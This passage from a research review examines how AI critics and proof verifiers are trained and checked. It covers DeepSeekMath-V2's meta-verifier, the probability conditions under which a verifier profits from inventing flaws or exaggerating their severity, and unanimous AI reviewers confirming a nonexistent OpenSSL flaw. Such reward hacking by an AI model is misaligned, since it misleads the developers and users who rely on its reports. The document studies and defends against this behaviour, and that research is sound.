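Independent experts should catch more false alarms, but they are expensive and often disagree about severity. Narrower questions might help. In *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), a proposal from the company Superficial Labs for training models on written rules, five annotators judged 500 model outputs. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.42) on broad questions, such as whether a piece of medical advice was good. Kappa rose to 0.73 when they had to decide whether the advice recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged contraindications. It reached 0.98 when they ran a program that checked a written rule, as expected, since the program gives everyone the same answer.

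Asking whether advice sticks to the approved list is different from asking whether it is good, since advice can stick to the list and still be bad. Even so, a developer could break severity down in the same way, by asking experts whether an outsider can trigger the flaw and whether it destroys data before asking how serious it is. Ball's study didn't test this.

Experts can only ever judge a sample. A developer who wants a verdict on every critique has to train a model to imitate them.

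### DeepSeek's second checker

The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for a critic of mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its issues and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians had scored a set of model-written proofs on the same scale, and the verifier's reward was

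$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the experts' score. (An analysis in the wrong format earned nothing.)

This reward did not depend on the issues the verifier listed. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 7 assumes the result it is supposed to prove. A verifier that gives the proof 0 but reports a nonexistent division by zero in step 3 still earns the full reward.

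Shao and colleagues fixed this with a second checker, which they call a meta-verifier:

1. Experts read the verifier's analyses and rated the quality of each one as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The researchers trained a second model to read a proof and an analysis of it, and to give the rating that the experts would have given.
3. They multiplied this rating into the verifier's reward, and trained the verifier further:

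$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the parts are multiplied, a correct score no longer makes up for invented reasons. In the example, the second checker should rate the analysis 0, so the verifier gets no reward.

The second checker is instructed to penalize false alarms but not missed errors. An analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. If all are well founded, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the defects. The second checker must accept an analysis that reports no defects, even when the proof contains obvious mistakes. A missed error lowers the reward only through the verifier's score for the proof.

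These rules also give some protection against exaggerated severity. A proof with only small slips should score 0.5. A verifier that calls the slips fatal and scores the proof 0 gets half the score reward, and the second checker should halve that again because the score doesn't fit the defects. The verifier ends up with 0.25, compared with 1 for an accurate report. This comes closer to penalizing exaggeration than other published rewards do, but the penalty depends on the overall score. If the proof also has a fatal error, 0 is the right score, and calling a slip fatal doesn't change it. The second checker might still lower the reward, since it has to judge whether the analysis of each defect is accurate, but Shao and colleagues don't report how often it does.

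### What the verifier can still gain by inventing

Multiplying in a second rating reduces the reward for inventing an issue but doesn't always remove it. As with the reward that Kong and colleagues used, inventing an error can pay when a verifier finds nothing wrong with a proof that is probably flawed. If the proof is fatally flawed with probability *q*, accepting it earns 1 − *q* on average. Inventing a fatal error earns a reward only if the proof really is flawed and the second checker also misses the invention, which happens with probability *f*. Inventing therefore pays when

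$$qf > 1 - q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{1}{1+f}$$

Without a second checker, *f* is 1, and the critic gains on average by inventing a flaw whenever the proof is more likely flawed than not. If the second checker misses 30% of invented flaws, *q*, the probability that the proof is flawed, has to be above 77% for the critic to gain. If it misses 10%, *q* has to be above 91%. On very hard problems, most attempted proofs may be that likely to be wrong.

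The three-level rating can also reward guessing. Suppose the proof is flawed, the second checker never makes a mistake, and the verifier has five independent suspicions about where the flaw is, each with a 20% chance of being right. Reporting one of them scores 0.2 on average. Reporting all five scores about 0.34, because an analysis that mixes real and unfounded defects still gets 0.5. Rating each defect separately, with a penalty for each false one, would remove this advantage.

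### From 0.85 to 0.96

With the second checker in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. This suggests it didn't improve just by reporting fewer issues, because it would then have accepted more flawed proofs.

The main weakness of the result is that the second checker did the rating. Training had just pushed the verifier to write analyses that the second checker rates highly, so the ratings would have risen even if the verifier had only learned which invented flaws the second checker misses. Experts could address this by rating analyses from before and after training without knowing which is which. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison, although experts had already rated analyses to train the second checker.

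The average is also hard to convert into a rate of invented issues. An average of 0.85 could mean that 15% of the analyses were worthless, that 30% mixed real and invented issues, or that some were only loosely worded.

There is indirect evidence that the verifier was useful. DeepSeek used its scores to train a model to write proofs, and experts judged that this model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the paper doesn't compare this model with one trained without the second checker, so the result doesn't show how much that checker contributed.

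The verifier's original reward did not depend on whether people liked its analyses. The verifier could invent issues and still earn the reward because nobody checked the ones it cited, and any reward without that check has the same problem. A contractor who rates a critique at least reads its claims, so human approval may discourage invented issues better than a reward for the right score alone.

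Kong and colleagues tested 11 existing models on flawed proofs. The average share that the models rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection also had to match the experts' reasons. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% for adequate reasons. About a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

### A claim without a method

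Ball uses the same reward formula as DeepSeek and reports that verifiers invented issues 19% of the time without a second checker and 4% of the time with one. This rate would be more useful than an average quality score because it measures invented flaws directly.

But Ball gives only the two percentages, not how many analyses they cover, who decided that an issue was invented, or whether 19% is a share of issues or of analyses. His method uses the second checker to filter reported issues, to remove or downweight bad training examples, and as part of the reward, and he doesn't identify which of these produced the drop. His experiments compare the full method with several alternatives, but none is the same method without the second checker. Until someone publishes that comparison, others can't assess the claimed fall from 19% to 4%.

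### Ten reviewers and one test

Adding more model reviewers is a poor substitute for running the code. Agarwal's method has AI agents try to disprove suspected security flaws. Agarwal reports that in one case, the agents suspected a padding oracle in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle is a weakness in which a program's responses reveal whether a tampered message was correctly formatted after decryption. An attacker who sends enough tampered messages can use those responses to recover a secret. Ten reviewers, including a more capable model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed the flaw and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10.

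The reported flaw didn't exist. Another agent, which hadn't seen the earlier discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them. The reviewers had all assumed that correct formatting meant the program had recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but a tampered message with correct formatting yields a wrong key, which then fails a later integrity check in the same way as bad formatting.

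(Agarwal also writes that more than 80 agents endorsed the flaw. That was the size of the whole OpenSSL campaign, so ten is probably the number that reviewed this claim in particular.)

Ten reviews would be strong evidence if the reviewers made independent mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. Agarwal cites earlier research in which models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Adding a different company's model helps somewhat. In another campaign, such a model found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first company's models had approved. After the OpenSSL case, Agarwal required a test or similar confirmation before reporting a security flaw. One person ran the project and changed the method along the way, so the project can't show how much each step contributed.

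Tests can be wrong too. In a campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, an agent wrote a program to show that the library leaked a secret value. The program appeared to confirm the leak, but it had detected its own calculation of the value. A developer who rewards a critic for tests it writes itself would need to guard against such errors, for example by running each test on a version of the code without the flaw.

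### What a test can't settle

A test can show that code misbehaves on a particular input, but not how much that matters. Agarwal's campaigns led to eight merged security-related fixes that received no CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability. The OpenSSL maintainers merged one as a security fix without a number because nobody had found a way to trigger the problem remotely. Two others, in wolfSSL, are in dispute. Running the code again wouldn't settle whether the flaws behind the eight fixes were vulnerabilities.

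Severity also depends on the easiest way to trigger a flaw, which a test may not find. Agarwal's agents wrongly rejected the flaw in the lcms2 library because the smallest file known to trigger it was 174 MB, and they saw no plausible way to deliver a file that large. An agent told to look for a stronger case then found a 4.8 KB file that worked. A test with the large file would have confirmed the bug but made it seem much less severe than it was.

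Whether a complaint about a design is valid often depends on what the designers intended. When Agarwal's agents looked for defects in the C++ language standard, several of them confirmed one that turned out to be a deliberate decision, recorded only in a list of changes between versions of a proposal. Running the same program through several compilers can show that they disagree, but someone still has to decide which is right.

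Summaries, essays and most scientific papers usually contain nothing a reader can run to test a critic's claim. A critic might write that a summary "dangerously omits" a side effect of a drug. A reader can check that the side effect is missing, but whether the omission is dangerous depends on who will use the summary.

If a developer penalizes only the false alarms that tests expose, the critic may learn to make claims that no test covers. It can lose reward for saying "this crashes on an empty list" but not for saying "this design could become a security risk." Nobody has published an experiment on this, but it would fit the pattern in Xu and colleagues' study, where a model overreported errors mainly where its reward didn't include a check on them. Tests therefore work best alongside another check on untestable claims.

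### Does the second checker inherit the problem?

A second checker is also a trained model, so it could have faults like the critic's. If people rewarded it for verdicts they found convincing, it would have the same incentive to mislead them. DeepSeek rewarded its second checker for matching expert ratings, so being harsh or lenient did not increase its reward. But nobody checked the reasons it gave for its ratings, just as nobody had originally checked the verifier's reasons. This does less harm in the second checker, because only its rating affects the verifier's reward.

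If the experts accept a certain kind of invented issue, the second checker learns to accept it too, and training can then push the verifier to report such issues. DeepSeek also trained one model as both verifier and second checker, so any misconception it has about mathematics is likely to affect both the issues it reports and its checks on them, as happened with the OpenSSL reviewers.

DeepSeek later relied on the second checker even more. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced the experts' scores for new proofs with an automated procedure. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the second checker voted on every analysis that reported issues. If enough of the harshest analyses passed the vote, their score became the proof's official score. An invented issue that the second checker accepted could then raise both parts of the reward, since the score that the verifier had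 to match also depended on the second checker's votes. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figures.

The best reply to these worries is that judging a stated flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the reason for having critics at all. Shao and colleagues make this argument for second checkers and add that models learn the easier task from fewer examples, though they don't publish measurements.

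In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b judge whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems and, separately, single proposed errors in those solutions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors. Some of the gap may arise because many proposed errors are easy to dismiss.

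The results from Kong and colleagues support the same conclusion. As a verifier, gpt-oss-120b rejected only 38.7% of flawed proofs. When the researchers used it to compare other models' reports with experts' notes on the proofs, it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. But this method requires expert notes on every proof, so it only scores reports against known errors.

The reply is weaker when checking a flaw requires the same knowledge as finding it. The OpenSSL reviewers were given a specific claim and still got it wrong because they shared the assumption behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also given each comment in the *ConceptRM* test, and it hid almost half of the good ones. Severity is likely to be even harder to check.

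Nie and colleagues have a second checker classify each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial, and their system rejects a solution only for a substantial error. The model that proposes errors doesn't make this judgment, so alarming wording matters only if it sways the checker. The approach suits mathematics, where an error either breaks the proof or doesn't. Nie and colleagues note that the line between minor and substantial depends on the task, and that an error acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

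Their training data also shows how easily the original loophole can return. For correct solutions, they labelled every proposed error as not substantial. For wrong solutions, a model that could see the reference answer judged each proposed error five times, and they kept only the errors it judged substantial at least three times. This left only substantial errors in wrong solutions, so the second checker could earn its full reward by working out whether the solution was correct, without considering the proposed error. Their main results wouldn't reveal this, because they measure whether the system accepted or rejected whole solutions. Keeping some invented errors in wrong solutions, labelled as not substantial, would close the loophole.

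### Checking the checker without another judge

Developers can avoid needing another checker for each checker by building test cases whose answers they already know. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) does this for programs that mark answers in reinforcement learning. It takes an answer known to be correct and rewrites it without changing its meaning, such as 1/2 as 0.5. If the program rejects the new version, it has made a mistake. If the rewrite changes the meaning instead, the program should reject it. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts on four programs this way, and nobody had to judge any of them.

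A critic's second checker could be tested in a similar way. A developer could take a comment that a test has confirmed, move it to a line where it isn't true, and see whether the second checker still accepts it. To test severity, the developer could write two comments on a bug that the project's maintainers have rated minor, one calling it minor and the other saying it "will cause data loss". The checker should accept only the first. No published work appears to have tested a second checker on pairs like these.

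It also helps if the critic has to make claims in a form that is easy to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) extends DeepSeek's kind of reward to a model that looks for faults in images, and compares two forms of output that the second checker could examine, a written explanation and a box drawn around the fault. A program could measure how much the box overlaps with a region that a person has marked, while a written explanation needs a reader. For code, the equivalent of the box is a line number, an input and the wrong output it produces. A severity claim could likewise name who can trigger the flaw and what they would gain, so that someone who knows the project can confirm or reject each part.
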